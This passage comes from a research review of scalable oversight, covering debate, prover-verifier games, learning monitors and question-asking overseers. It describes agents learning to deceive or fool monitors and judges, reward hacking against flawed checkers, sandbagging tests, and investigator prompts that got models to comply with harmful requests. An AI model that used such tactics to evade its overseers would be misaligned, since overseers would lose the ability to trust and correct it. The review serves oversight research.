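
The overseer in that game can check a message but cannot ask for one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends the game to several rounds in which the overseer also sends messages. In theory, this greatly expands what the overseer can verify. One message from the agent is enough only for problems whose true claims have short proofs, while several rounds of questioning are enough for every problem in PSPACE. Questioning two agents that cannot communicate with each other extends this to NEXP.

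Hammond and Adam-Day proved that the sound and complete ways of questioning an agent correspond to the approximate equilibria of their game when the overseer commits first. However, the theorem applies when the players are scored on their worst case. Training normally improves an average score, which can stay high even if the overseer always misses one rare kind of false claim.

Hammond and Adam-Day compared four protocols, in which the overseer read a single message from the agent, judged a debate, questioned one agent, or questioned two agents separately. They trained both the overseer and the agents in each protocol. The first task was to decide whether two graphs are *isomorphic*. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if they have the same pattern of connections. Each graph had about ten points. They limited the overseer's network so that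 it could not reach high accuracy alone.

Overseers that questioned one agent learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, while the other three protocols brought no improvement. This is probably because a simple question works well here. The overseer picks a random point in one graph and asks the agent for the matching point in the other. If the agent can supply one, the graphs are probably isomorphic. An overseer that cannot send messages cannot use this method, which Hammond and Adam-Day suggest is harder to learn with two agents. Overseers that were too weak to solve the task alone gained the most.

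The second task was much closer to real oversight. GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a Python program met its written description, with GPT-4o as the agent. Half of the programs were correct, and half contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. In each of eight training rounds, the models produced conversations, and the researchers retrained them on the successful ones.

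Questioning one or two agents improved accuracy by about 11% compared with an overseer trained alone, more than debate or a single message did. Questioning two agents also left the fewest programs that the overseer misjudged in all ten attempts. But the comparison probably overstates the benefit of questioning. The lone overseer began by rejecting too many programs, and training made this worse because it kept only conversations with correct verdicts, most of which were rejections. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the overseer's guesses with the true answers during training, the lone overseer became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the other protocols changed little. Under every protocol, the change also reduced the number of programs that the overseer consistently misjudged.

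### Training the agent to be checkable

Joint training can also aim to improve the agent's answers instead of the overseer's questions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained both sides on school mathematics problems with known answers. Their overseer read a complete solution and scored how likely it was to be correct, without asking any questions.

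In each round, the researchers first trained a fresh copy of the overseer to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions, using examples from the agents of all earlier rounds. Keeping the old examples should stop old tricks from working again. The researchers then trained the agent against the new overseer, telling it at random to be "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful agent got the most reward for correct solutions that convinced the overseer, and a sneaky agent got the most for incorrect solutions that convinced the overseer.

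To measure whether the overseers were improving, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky agents against each one and counted the training steps those agents needed to fool it. Later overseers took longer to fool. When the overseer's initial training had used a hundredth as much computing power as the agent's, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps.

Training worked poorly when the overseer was much smaller than the agent or equally large. When the overseer had a ten-thousandth of the agent's computing power, training was unstable and produced weak agents whose solutions were hard to follow. An overseer as large as the agent did not become more robust, perhaps because a model can easily predict the mistakes of another model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen training settings might also explain these failures.

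Over the training rounds, people given 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful agent's work. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky agent's work. So training an agent to write answers that a small model can check more easily may also make them easier for people to check, but an agent that learns to fool the model may also get better at fooling people.

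The helpful agent solved fewer problems than an agent trained only to get the right answer, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. However, the solutions from the agent trained only for correctness became long and largely unintelligible. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the work between a fixed model, which solves the problem, and the trained agent, which must write a checkable solution that ends in the same answer.

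*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains only the agent. A person writes the overseer as an ordinary program and proves that it is sound against every possible agent. The agent learns to give an answer and respond to the program's questions, either by imitating conversations that the program accepted or by reinforcement learning with acceptance as the reward.

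Amit and colleagues tested the idea by training a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer correct. For example, an agent that answers 53 for 212 and 159 can point out that 212 − 159 = 53. The overseer divides both numbers by 53 to confirm that it is a common divisor. No larger common divisor can exist, because it would also have to divide their difference, which is 53.

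Optimizing an agent for approval is safe if the overseer is sound. For example, if the overseer accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 1%, an agent that passes 95% of the time must be right at least 94% of the time, however it was trained. But somebody has to design a sound check for each kind of task, which is the work that a learned overseer is supposed to avoid. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) instead keeps the agent fixed and trains the overseer.

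### What training does to a fixed overseer

Most overseers make errors, and a learning agent can find them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares exact and flawed checkers. A model had to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them. Training for 150 steps against an exact checker raised its true score on new cases from 0.73 to 0.87. One flawed checker tested whether the explanation included the important features but did not penalize irrelevant ones. Against this checker, the model learned to cite more features, and its training score ended at 0.97 while its true score fell to 0.69. One of the four kinds of flaw tested did no damage.

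Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether the overseer's own skill or the gap in ability between overseer and agent better predicts how long an imperfect overseer will last before the agent learns to mislead it. Wang trained two small agents on school mathematics against eight fixed judges, in 12 pairings, with the judge's approval as the reward.

Judges that were initially better at scoring right answers above wrong ones were fooled less by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69). One comparison planned in advance paired a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 0.5-billion agent, and a 7-billion judge with a 1.5-billion agent. The first judge was further ahead of its agent in skill and in relative size, but its agent fooled it 3.5 times sooner. This counts against the idea that the gap between judge and agent determines how easily the judge is fooled, although 12 pairings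 are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own skill. Only one judge was smaller than its agent, and it solved the problems about as well as the agent did, so the study provides little evidence about overseers that are much weaker than their agents.

Late in training, the most resistant judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%. Judges of similar size from different model families also differed widely. These were small models answering yes or no without reasoning, so a judge that reasons before answering may be harder to mislead. Still, a developer would do better to measure a judge's accuracy than to rely on its size.

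Kenton and colleagues protected a fixed judge by giving it a critic that learned alongside the agent. In their 2026 experiments with competition mathematics, one model acted as both agent and critic. Its reward as the agent was the share of the judge's votes in favour of a solution, and its reward as the critic was the share against. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same through most of the training instead of steadily falling. The agent's accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher than without a critic and stayed near that peak. This gain closed a little under half of the gap to a model trained on the answer key.

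In preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, so the critic seems to need to keep learning. But a learning critic can also exploit the judge. Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the agent exploited it sooner, but letting the agent reply to the critic made up for part of the loss.

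Some of the stability may have come from giving the agent less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps. Debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the agent's solutions. An overseer that cannot recognize good evidence limits how much a critic can help. Kenton and colleagues also found that a critic trained with an answer key learned to recognize correct solutions well, but only slowly learned to convince the judge of the truth.

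In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) compared what agents learn from a fixed judge when they argue against an opponent (debaters) and when they argue alone (consultants). The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained beforehand on human verdicts, could see a story only through quotes. Training debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training consultants made them more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

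After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted 70% less, although that fall was barely statistically significant. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to a different judge. The debaters' success rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned, at least in part, what persuaded one particular judge.

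### A monitor that keeps learning

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared fixed overseers with one that learns during training. They divided the overseer's job between two models. A *monitor* reads the full record of the agent's actions and either accuses it of a specific deception or reports none. A fixed *verifier* then decides whether the record supports the accusation. A supported accusation rewards the monitor and penalizes the agent. The monitor loses reward if it makes a false accusation or misses a deception.

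The monitor has to quote evidence from the record, and a text search confirms that the quotes are genuine before the verifier considers them. Without this check, the verifier approved about half of the false accusations, and the agent kept cheating almost all the time.

The agents had first learned to deceive through ordinary reinforcement learning. In a question-answering task, for instance, they used a forbidden source of answers nearly every time. With a fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply. The monitor caught simple deception, but the agent kept trying new wordings, and as soon as one went undetected, training reinforced it. A monitor that kept learning could respond to each new evasion.

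In role-playing tasks where the agent had a hidden motive or mistake, the agent with 8 billion parameters deceived the user in 97% of cases under a monitor that did not learn, and in 7% under a monitor of the same design that did. In the question-answering task, use of the forbidden source was 25% under the fixed monitor and zero under the learning one, and the share of questions answered correctly without that source was 38% and 47%, respectively.

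A monitor with only 3 billion parameters also worked on the 8-billion-parameter agent. It caught less than the larger monitor at first and needed more updates, but the final results were about as good, with deception in 6% of the role-playing cases. This is encouraging for weak overseers, but the small monitor had help from a fixed verifier with 8 billion parameters, as many as the agent.

The agent can also still try to mislead the verifier. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is still the outcome of the game if the verifier's expected score is never wrong by more than half the reward for a correct accusation, and if the penalties outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving. Nobody can confirm the first condition for a language model on every possible record. The experiments suggest that the condition held well enough in these three environments, two of which had clearly marked forbidden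 tools.

### Evidence or a familiar style

Only one of these studies trained an overseer to send questions:

| Study | What learns | What stays fixed | Does the overseer ask questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Agent and overseer | Neither | No |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | Agent and overseer | Neither | Yes |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Agent and overseer | Neither | No |
| Amit and colleagues | Agent | Hand-written overseer | Yes, by fixed rules |
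| Arnesen and colleagues | Debaters or consultants | Judge | No |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Agent and critic | Judge | No |
| Li and colleagues | Agent and monitor | Verifier | No |
| Wang | Agent | Judge | No |

Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers have mainly used prover-verifier games to make a model's output easier to check. The evidence that training can teach an overseer what to ask is therefore limited to one result on a graph puzzle and one modest result on short programs.

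An overseer could score well without having learned to ask for evidence. Anil and colleagues warn that an overseer may learn its partner's "tell", an incidental feature of its messages that tends to accompany false claims. For example, if an agent's false solutions tend to be longer than its true ones, an overseer can do well by rejecting long solutions. It might still ask for tests, because conversations with tests were common in training, but then decide by length.

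Training against a capable opponent should eliminate such habits. An agent with a false claim will copy any feature that earns acceptance, if it can, until the feature no longer separates true claims from false ones. The overseer can then rely only on signals that an agent cannot produce for a false claim, like the proofs in the toy problem. But this works only for features the agent learns to imitate. An overseer can succeed against an unskilled agent with poor methods, so it needs to train against one that is good at misleading. Hammond and Adam-Day caution that such agents could also learn to manipulate people.

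Freezing the overseer and continuing to attack it is a good way to reveal whether it relies on habits that give the agent away. Anil and colleagues kept training the same agent, which could then drop those habits. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky agents, which would not necessarily share the original agent's habits. Surviving such attacks does not establish soundness, because an overseer that holds out for 8,000 steps may fail after 80,000, or against an agent that searches differently.

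The need for labelled cases is harder to avoid. Anil and colleagues, Hammond and Adam-Day, and Kirchner and colleagues all train the overseer on them, but people most need an overseer where they have no labels. Kenton and colleagues and Li and colleagues train without labels by relying on a fixed judge or verifier, but its errors then limit how well the training can work. Developers can also create labels by planting faults in good work, as Hammond and Adam-Day did by having a weak model add bugs to programs, but a more capable agent's mistakes may look quite different.

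An overseer trained on easy cases would have to work on harder ones, but these experiments mostly tested it on new cases of the same kind, so they leave open whether it could. Learning to spot a telltale sign that the agent is misleading it would be unlikely to help on harder cases. Learning to ask a good question might, but even a good question can work less often there. Suppose two graphs of ten points differ in a way that leaves one point without a match. An overseer that asks about a random point finds the unmatched one one time in ten. If the graphs have 1,000 points and still only one lacks a match, it finds that point one time in 1,000. The overseer would have to ask many more questions or invent a better one. Hammond and Adam-Day's overseer learned from whether its final verdict was right, which is a poor guide to which of its questions had helped.

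## Rewarding the overseer for useful requests

Rewarding the overseer for the right verdict reinforces every question it asked, including those that didn't help. To reward only the useful questions, a developer needs to measure how useful each one was.

The hidden-story experiments already contained one. In each round, Michael and colleagues had the overseer state a probability for each answer. When the overseer stopped, its score was

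log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability it gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times it had chosen to continue. The overseers were people on hourly pay, and the score affected only their place on a leaderboard. But the same formula could serve as a reward for training a model.

The first term is 0 for an overseer that is certain of the right answer, −1 for one that gives it 50%, and −6.6 for one that gives it 1%. The rule is *proper*, meaning an overseer gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. An overseer that is two-thirds sure can expect −0.92 if it reports two-thirds, but −1.21 if it reports 90%. The second term penalizes extra rounds. With unlimited rounds, the experts could have revealed the whole story, and the overseer would have known as much as they did.

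### What a question is worth

Suppose the overseer starts at even odds and would score −1 if it stopped there. It then runs a check that true claims always pass and false claims pass half the time, like Freivalds' check on a matrix product. Three-quarters of all claims pass, and two-thirds of those are true, so after a pass the overseer should report a two-thirds probability that the claim is true and expect a score of −0.92. When a claim fails, the overseer knows it is false and can score 0. The average score is −0.69, which is 0.31 better than stopping at once. This improvement is the check's *information gain*, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question that starts at even odds.

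Suppose the overseer asks for an explanation instead, and the agent can explain false claims just as well as true ones. The explanation doesn't change the odds that the claim is true, so the overseer gains nothing and is still penalized for using a round.

| Request, starting at even odds | Information gain (bits) | Gain after the charge of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| A check that false claims pass half the time | 0.31 | 0.26 |
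| A check that false claims pass nine times in ten | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| One random requirement from a schedule with one conflict among 100 | 0.005 | −0.045 |
| An explanation that true and false claims produce equally often | 0 | −0.05 |

The charge also determines when to stop. After six passed matrix checks, an overseer that started at even odds is 98.5% sure, and a seventh check is worth 0.0497 bits, slightly less than the charge. An overseer that started 90% sure should stop after three. The overseer should not request any checks of the schedule, since the charges for 100 checks would total 5 points and the checks could gain it at most 1. An overseer trained on this reward would learn to leave the schedule unchecked and report 50%. If an undetected conflict would do real harm, the developer has to lower the charge.

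These values hold only for the agent that produced the pass rates. If the agent learns to get 90% of its false claims past the first check in the table, the gain falls from 0.31 to 0.05. An overseer that did not notice the change would still report a two-thirds probability that the claim is true after every pass. Its average score would be −1.01 even before the charge, which is worse than if it had never asked. This is one reason to train the overseer against an agent that keeps adapting.

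A high average gain also does not establish the false-pass bound that Zhang and colleagues require. An overseer could earn a good average reward even if some untried agent would pass its line of questioning every time.

### Giving credit to single requests

Each request can be scored by the change it makes in log₂(*p*). These changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, so the overseer cannot earn more by swinging between confident opinions, but it does learn sooner which answers helped. The method needs cases with known answers and a stated probability after every round, and the hidden-story experiments had both.

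Scoring each request by its immediate effect undervalues requests that make later ones more useful. For example, when the agent says its new sorting routine gives "the same output", asking what that means doesn't yet reveal whether the claim is true. But suppose that 90% of false claims would pass the overseer's next test without a definition, and only 50% with one. The test alone would gain 0.002 after the charge, while the definition and the test together would gain 0.21, even though they take two rounds. An overseer rewarded only for the next answer would learn to skip the definition.

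*Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (Du, Dwork and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interviews people about their skills, because modest people leave things out of their profiles. One small network picks questions from a fixed list that people can inspect beforehand, and another estimates the probability *f* that the person has a certain skill. During training, the system simulates the answers to a candidate question and to later ones, then rewards the question by how certain the estimate has become, measured as 2|*f* − 0.5|.

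Rewarding the overseer for certainty is risky when the agent may be lying. Suppose an agent's explanation raises the overseer's confidence in a claim from 50% to 80%, whether or not the claim is true. The certainty reward is then 0.6. The reward for the matrix check averages only 0.5, because a pass leaves the overseer only two-thirds confident, so training on certainty would favour the explanation. The logarithmic score favours the check, which gains 0.31 on average, while the explanation loses 0.32.

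Du and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because their simulated users told the truth and the estimating network learned from the correct answers. An overseer whose estimates came from honest agents would not have this protection against a dishonest one. The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of choosing questions well. The system asked two questions to find out whether someone had leadership skills, but its rise in accuracy from 93.7% to 100% came from correcting the estimates for personality bias.

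A different way to assign credit is to remove a question and see whether the verdict changes. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DecomposeRL*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to check claims against a document by asking itself questions and answering them from the text. A larger model then tried to reach a verdict from the answers alone, with and without each one:

| Verdict with the answer | Verdict without it | Reward for the question |
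|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 |

The set of questions gets the score of its worst question, so several good questions cannot make up for a misleading one. The researchers had first asked a model to rate each question's relevance, but it gave about 0.9 to almost every question, including ones that strayed from the claim or led to the wrong verdict. A developer who has a model grade an overseer's requests by how sensible they sound might have the same problem.

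Training on about 5,500 claims raised the model's accuracy from 83.3% to 86.3% on nine sets of claims similar to its training data, and from 68.5% to 69.8% on two unfamiliar sets. These gains are modest, and the scores before training are for the same model told to reason step by step. The leave-one-out reward seems to have mattered for the unfamiliar claims, where accuracy fell by 4.8 points without it, while accuracy on the familiar kind barely changed.

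If two checks would each expose a false claim, removing either one leaves the verdict right, so the method gives each only 0.5. That is reasonable when questions take a lot of resources to answer, but an overseer often wants a second independent check.

Roy Dipta and colleagues also trained a version using correct verdicts for only a tenth of its claims. For the rest, training used the majority verdict among the model's own attempts as the correct one. This version lost only 1.7 points on familiar claims and 0.1 on unfamiliar ones. The method works when the document is accurate. If a deceptive agent replaced the document and its lie fooled most of the attempts, the wrong verdict would be treated as correct, and training would reward the questions that had failed to expose the lie.

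### Learning when to ask

Coding agents often guess when an instruction is incomplete. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks designed to penalize guessing, half about querying databases and half about changing software. People wrote three to five gaps into each task. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit. The agent can ask a simulated person questions. The simulated person supplies the missing fact if a question targets one of the gaps, and otherwise replies only that the question is irrelevant.

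To score the questions, the researchers combine *precision*, the share of questions that target a gap, with *recall*, the share of gaps that the questions resolve. Their measure, Ask-F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is just 14.5%. Agents score badly whether they ask about everything or nothing.

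Capable agents did poorly at asking for missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the facts, but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the software tasks, it fell from 69% to 9%. The newer GPT-5.5 did better on the software tasks, at 32%. Agents also had to explore before they knew what to ask. When Claude could read a database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An overseer that sees only the agent's claim and none of its work would probably have the same difficulty.

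Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B to ask questions. The model earned 0.3 for each question that found a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and at the end earned the fraction of gaps it had found. In a task with five gaps, finding a new one is therefore worth 0.5 in total, and a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a one-in-six chance of finding one. The agent that asked 50 questions would score −2.6. A penalty on an overseer's requests would likewise determine how speculative a request could be and still be worth making.

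The trained model asked more precise questions, found more of the gaps and solved more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and training only on software tasks improved its questions about databases, though both gains were smaller than those from training on the kind of task being tested. The researchers conclude that the model learned to recognise uncertainty it could not resolve by itself. That would help overseers, who will meet unfamiliar work. But database and software tasks have a lot in common, and each test used only 30 tasks, so one task shifts the success rate by more than three percentage points.

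The simulated person is far more helpful than a deceptive agent because it knows the answer, never lies, and says when a question was not useful. An agent gives the overseer a fluent answer whether or not the question is useful.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) comes a little closer with a benchmark, AskBench. Half of its 800 problems leave out necessary detail. The rest are complete, but the simulated user has added confident false statements, such as a wrong step in a calculation, which the model has to identify and correct before it answers. Each problem has a checklist of the missing details or false statements.

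The model receives a reward or penalty on each turn. While gathering information, it gets 0.8 for a question that addresses some of the checklist and 1.0 for one that addresses all of it. It loses 0.8 for a question that addresses none of the checklist and 2 for answering too soon. On the last turn, it gets 1 for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer, and loses 2 for asking another question instead of answering.

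The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on missing details and another on false statements. The table shows their results with up to three turns. "Checklist resolved" is the share of final answers that came after the model had dealt with every checklist item, and "needless questions" is the share of problems in which it kept asking after that.

| Problems and model | Correct answers | Checklist resolved | Needless questions |
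|---|---|---|---|
| Missing details, before training | 33% | 21% | 0.3% |
| Missing details, trained on missing details | 62% | 68% | 3% |
| False statements, before training | 44% | 19% | 0.8% |
| False statements, trained on false statements | 55% | 89% | 46% |
| False statements, trained on missing details | 63% | 64% | 21% |

The model trained on false statements corrected far more of them than the model trained on missing details, but it answered fewer of those problems correctly. It also kept asking unnecessary questions in almost half of them. The reward may encourage this because it counts all the checklist items that a question mentions, even those that an earlier answer settled. Both trained models also became more likely to question users whose instructions were already clear. In one test, the model answered all such requests directly before training, while the two trained versions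 answered 63% and 50% of them directly. A per-question reward can teach an overseer to ask unnecessary questions, which would waste its own time and the agent's.

Better questions probably don't explain all of the gain in accuracy. The model trained on missing details also improved from 65% to 94% on a standard set of medical questions that omit nothing, so it had no reason to ask for more. It either learned a good deal of medicine during training or benefited in some other way. The checklist results are better evidence that its questions improved.

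The false statements in AskBench make it more like oversight, but the user is not trying to get them accepted, and the problem contains everything needed to refute them. The overseer never has to get evidence from someone who would rather withhold it.

### Copying good questioners

A developer could avoid the difficulty of designing a reward by collecting conversations in which someone questioned an expert well and training a model to imitate the questions. Zhao and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment. The model asked better questions on problems with missing details but got worse at unfamiliar tasks, particularly health conversations, so they switched to reinforcement learning. In the claim-checking experiments, a rival system whose question-writer had learned from examples scored 78.6% on the familiar sets, while the untrained model scored 83.7% by simply giving a verdict,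 though the two systems also differed in other ways.

Like these results, the earlier attempts to teach GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from successful human questioners gave little reason for confidence. A transcript records what a good questioner asked, but not the questions they considered and rejected, or what would have changed their mind. A question that exposed one agent's lie may not expose an agent that has prepared for it. Imitation may still be a useful first stage, because a model that never asks for a test cannot be rewarded for asking.

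### Searching for bad behaviour

A model can also learn to question another model by trying to make it misbehave. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), an *investigator* gets a description of a behaviour, such as a particular false statement, and must write a prompt that makes a target model produce it.

The researchers got their first training examples easily, by giving the target ordinary prompts and recording its replies. They trained the investigator to work backwards from each reply to its prompt. The investigator then wrote several prompts for each behaviour, and training favoured those that made the behaviour more likely. When the goal was a specific piece of text, the researchers could compare prompts exactly because the target was fixed and its output probabilities were known. For broader behaviours, another model judged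 whether the reply fitted the description.

Some investigators learned to get a target to produce a sentence by telling it to repeat the sentence. These prompts earned a high reward but revealed nothing interesting about the target. The researchers therefore ran the training again with a penalty for prompts like those the earlier investigator tended to use, and repeated this several times. Later investigators found other strategies, such as opening with a summary or a list of topics that the target would naturally continue.

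The investigators got Llama-3.1 8B to comply with every request in a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and Llama-3.3 70B to comply with 98% of them. They also got the target model to make false statements 85% of the time. Training an overseer could use the same penalty for repetition. If the overseer keeps earning reward from one good request, the agent has to prepare only for that request, and the penalty would push the overseer to find others.

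This differs from questioning an agent about its work mainly in what success and failure mean. A harmful reply proves that the target can give one. If the investigator finds nothing, the target may be safe, or the investigator may have missed the right prompt. The method therefore gives much better grounds for rejecting a target than for accepting one. The target also stayed the same throughout and had no claim of its own to defend.

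### Turning questions into experiments

*Foundation Models for Oversight*, published in July 2026 by the AI research organisation Transluce, proposes extending this idea to almost any question about a model. It describes an assistant that would turn a question into a short program, run it on the model under study, and learn from the results to predict what other programs would show.

One of its examples concerns *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The program generates 20 tasks and gives each to the model twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation and once without. Another model rates the technical skill of every reply from 0 to 10. The program then prints whether replies to the unlabelled versions scored more than 1.5 points higher on average, followed by a description of the tasks.

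The order of printing matters because language models learn by predicting what comes next in a text, so a model that reads the result first has to work out what sort of task probably produced it. After enough training, a user could supply the result they are worried about, a gap of more than 1.5 points, and the assistant would suggest tasks on which the model sandbags. The user could then run the program on those tasks to check the suggestions.

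In his plan, Steinhardt proposes getting enough examples by having an AI system write about 100,000 programs based on experiments described in machine-learning papers. Running each program on about 10,000 inputs would produce roughly a trillion tokens of training text. He would then use reinforcement learning to teach the assistant to search for rare behaviours over several attempts, and after that train it on people's questions and their ratings of its programs. The finished assistant would return a program, an explanation of why it captures the question, suggested inputs and records of the runs.

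All of this is a proposal. It divides the work into five stages, beginning with single tasks and about 10,000 examples, and states what each stage should show before the next one starts. It also includes an imagined session in which the assistant looks for prompts that make a model switch languages mid-reply and improves its score from 0.09 to 0.66 over three attempts. Steinhardt's (2026) abstract for a September talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*, describes the same goal and opening questions. No results from the five stages seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest thing to evidence that the approach can work is the investigator experiments, from a paper Steinhardt co-wrote.

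Running code reliably shows what each program prints, but a program may fail to capture the question, so the training data can be wrong even though the plan says it never can be. For example, a model that recognised the 20 tasks as a test even without the label would sandbag both with and without it, and the program's output would show no gap. The ratings also depend on another model's judgement. The plan has people review whether the programs match the questions, and an overseer's skill would still matter in that review.

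A large gap can also appear by chance. If a model never sandbags but the measured gap varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about 60 of every 10,000 task descriptions would show a gap above 1.5 points. An assistant that searched through many descriptions would tend to find these, so the user should repeat the program with newly generated tasks before believing the result.

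Unlike the overseers in the consultancy experiments, Transluce's assistant would not have to ask the agent anything. It would learn about the agent by running it, much as an overseer tests a prediction about a changed input, so a persuasive explanation could not mislead it directly. But it would need to run the agent without limit and, for some questions, to read the agent's internal activations or retrain it. Developers have that access, but most customers do not. The plan also covers only how a model behaves, not whether a particular piece of its work is correct.

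### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested rewarding a weak overseer for each request that obtains checkable evidence from a stronger, possibly deceptive agent. Hammond and Adam-Day's overseer questioned a stronger and sometimes misleading agent, but its reward depended on the verdict rather than on each request. The experiments that reward individual questions used a truthful user, a trusted document or a fixed target instead of such an agent.

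Part of the difficulty is finding enough cases where the answer is known but the agent's mistakes are hard to see. Programs are a promising source, because running a program shows what it does. In *PyINE*, St-Charles, Palmas and colleagues recorded nearly a million program runs, including the values of variables during each run. They also made more than 500,000 altered versions of the programs, adding comments, descriptions or unused tests that suggest a right or wrong answer without changing what the program does. They trained a small model to predict the results, and it became good at the task, but misleading comments still led it to wrong answers.

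Simple overseers trained to spot the model's errors did well on ordinary programs but sometimes did worse than chance on misleading ones. Giving them more misleading examples helped only a little. An overseer that learns what to ask from an agent's common mistakes could fail in the same way, and would then have no useful question to ask about a rare but important mistake.

St-Charles and colleagues also let a language model interrogate the predictor briefly. This sometimes worked better than reading the predictor's answer once, especially when the interrogator worked through the program itself. At other times the two agreed almost immediately, even on a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that overseers may need to request evidence about particular steps. For example, an overseer could ask what value a variable held after the third pass through a loop, then check the reply against the recorded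 run. Training could then reward each request according to how well the replies separated right predictions from wrong ones, but the interrogators in this study were not trained this way.

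## Measuring whether the questioning works

An overseer trained to ask a stronger agent for checkable evidence could reach more correct verdicts overall while also accepting more false claims. Overall accuracy is therefore an obvious but insufficient test for the missing experiment.

In a hypothetical example, an agent submits 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true. Before training, the overseer accepts 80% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. After training, it accepts 95% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones.

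| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 640 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| False claims accepted | 60 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Right verdicts | 78% | 84% |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 8.6% | 13.6% |

The overseer has become more trusting. Its accuracy rises by six points, even though it accepts twice as many false claims, because most of this agent's claims are true. If half the claims had been false, the same change would have lowered accuracy from 75% to 67.5%.

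*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that one judge was right 60.8% of the time just by agreeing with every puzzle solution its agent defended.

### What to count

Four measures give a fuller picture than accuracy:

- *False acceptance* is the share of false claims that the overseer accepts.
- *False rejection* is the share of true claims that it rejects.
- *The share decided* is the share of all claims on which it gives a verdict instead of passing the case to someone else.
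- *Cost per verdict* is the total cost of all the reviews, including those that ended without a verdict, divided by the number of verdicts.

False acceptance and false rejection have to be reported together, because an overseer that rejects everything never accepts a false claim. One way to combine them is *Youden's J*, the share of true claims accepted minus the share of false claims accepted. It is zero for any overseer whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, including one that accepts every claim. In the example it falls from 0.50 to 0.35. Elasky and colleagues added this measure after a reader pointed out that their original one could favour a judge merely for dividing its guesses more evenly.

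An overseer can also lower both error rates by deciding only the easy cases. If it reviews 1,000 claims at $0.50 each and decides only 400, each verdict costs $1.25, and someone still has to deal with the other 600.

Showing that an overseer rarely accepts false claims requires testing it on many of them. At 95% confidence, an overseer that accepts none of 50 false claims could still have a false acceptance rate of almost 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence requires 299 false claims with none accepted.

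### Whether honesty pays

If an agent learns from the overseer's verdicts, it matters whether the truth earns more approval than a lie. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure this with the *agent score difference*. They run each question twice, with an agent that argues for the right answer in one run and for a wrong answer in the other. Each time, they record the probability that the overseer gives to the agent's answer. The difference is

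ln(probability given to the right answer when the agent argues for it) − ln(probability given to the wrong answer when the agent argues for it).

If the overseer believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to one, since they come from separate conversations. A difference of zero means the overseer is as likely to believe the lying agent as the truthful one. If we treat the acceptance rates in the earlier example as probabilities, training lowers the difference from 0.98 to 0.46.

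The difference is zero for an overseer that always believes the agent, no matter how accurate the overseer is. In Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' trials on school mathematics problems, such an overseer would have been right more than 90% of the time, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer that often.

They then tried several protocols on 100 of these problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the overseer and stronger models as agents, using a version of the score that runs from −2 to 2. The overseer's opinion scored 1.24 unaided and 1.23 after it read a single one-sided argument. When the overseer could question the agent, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42.

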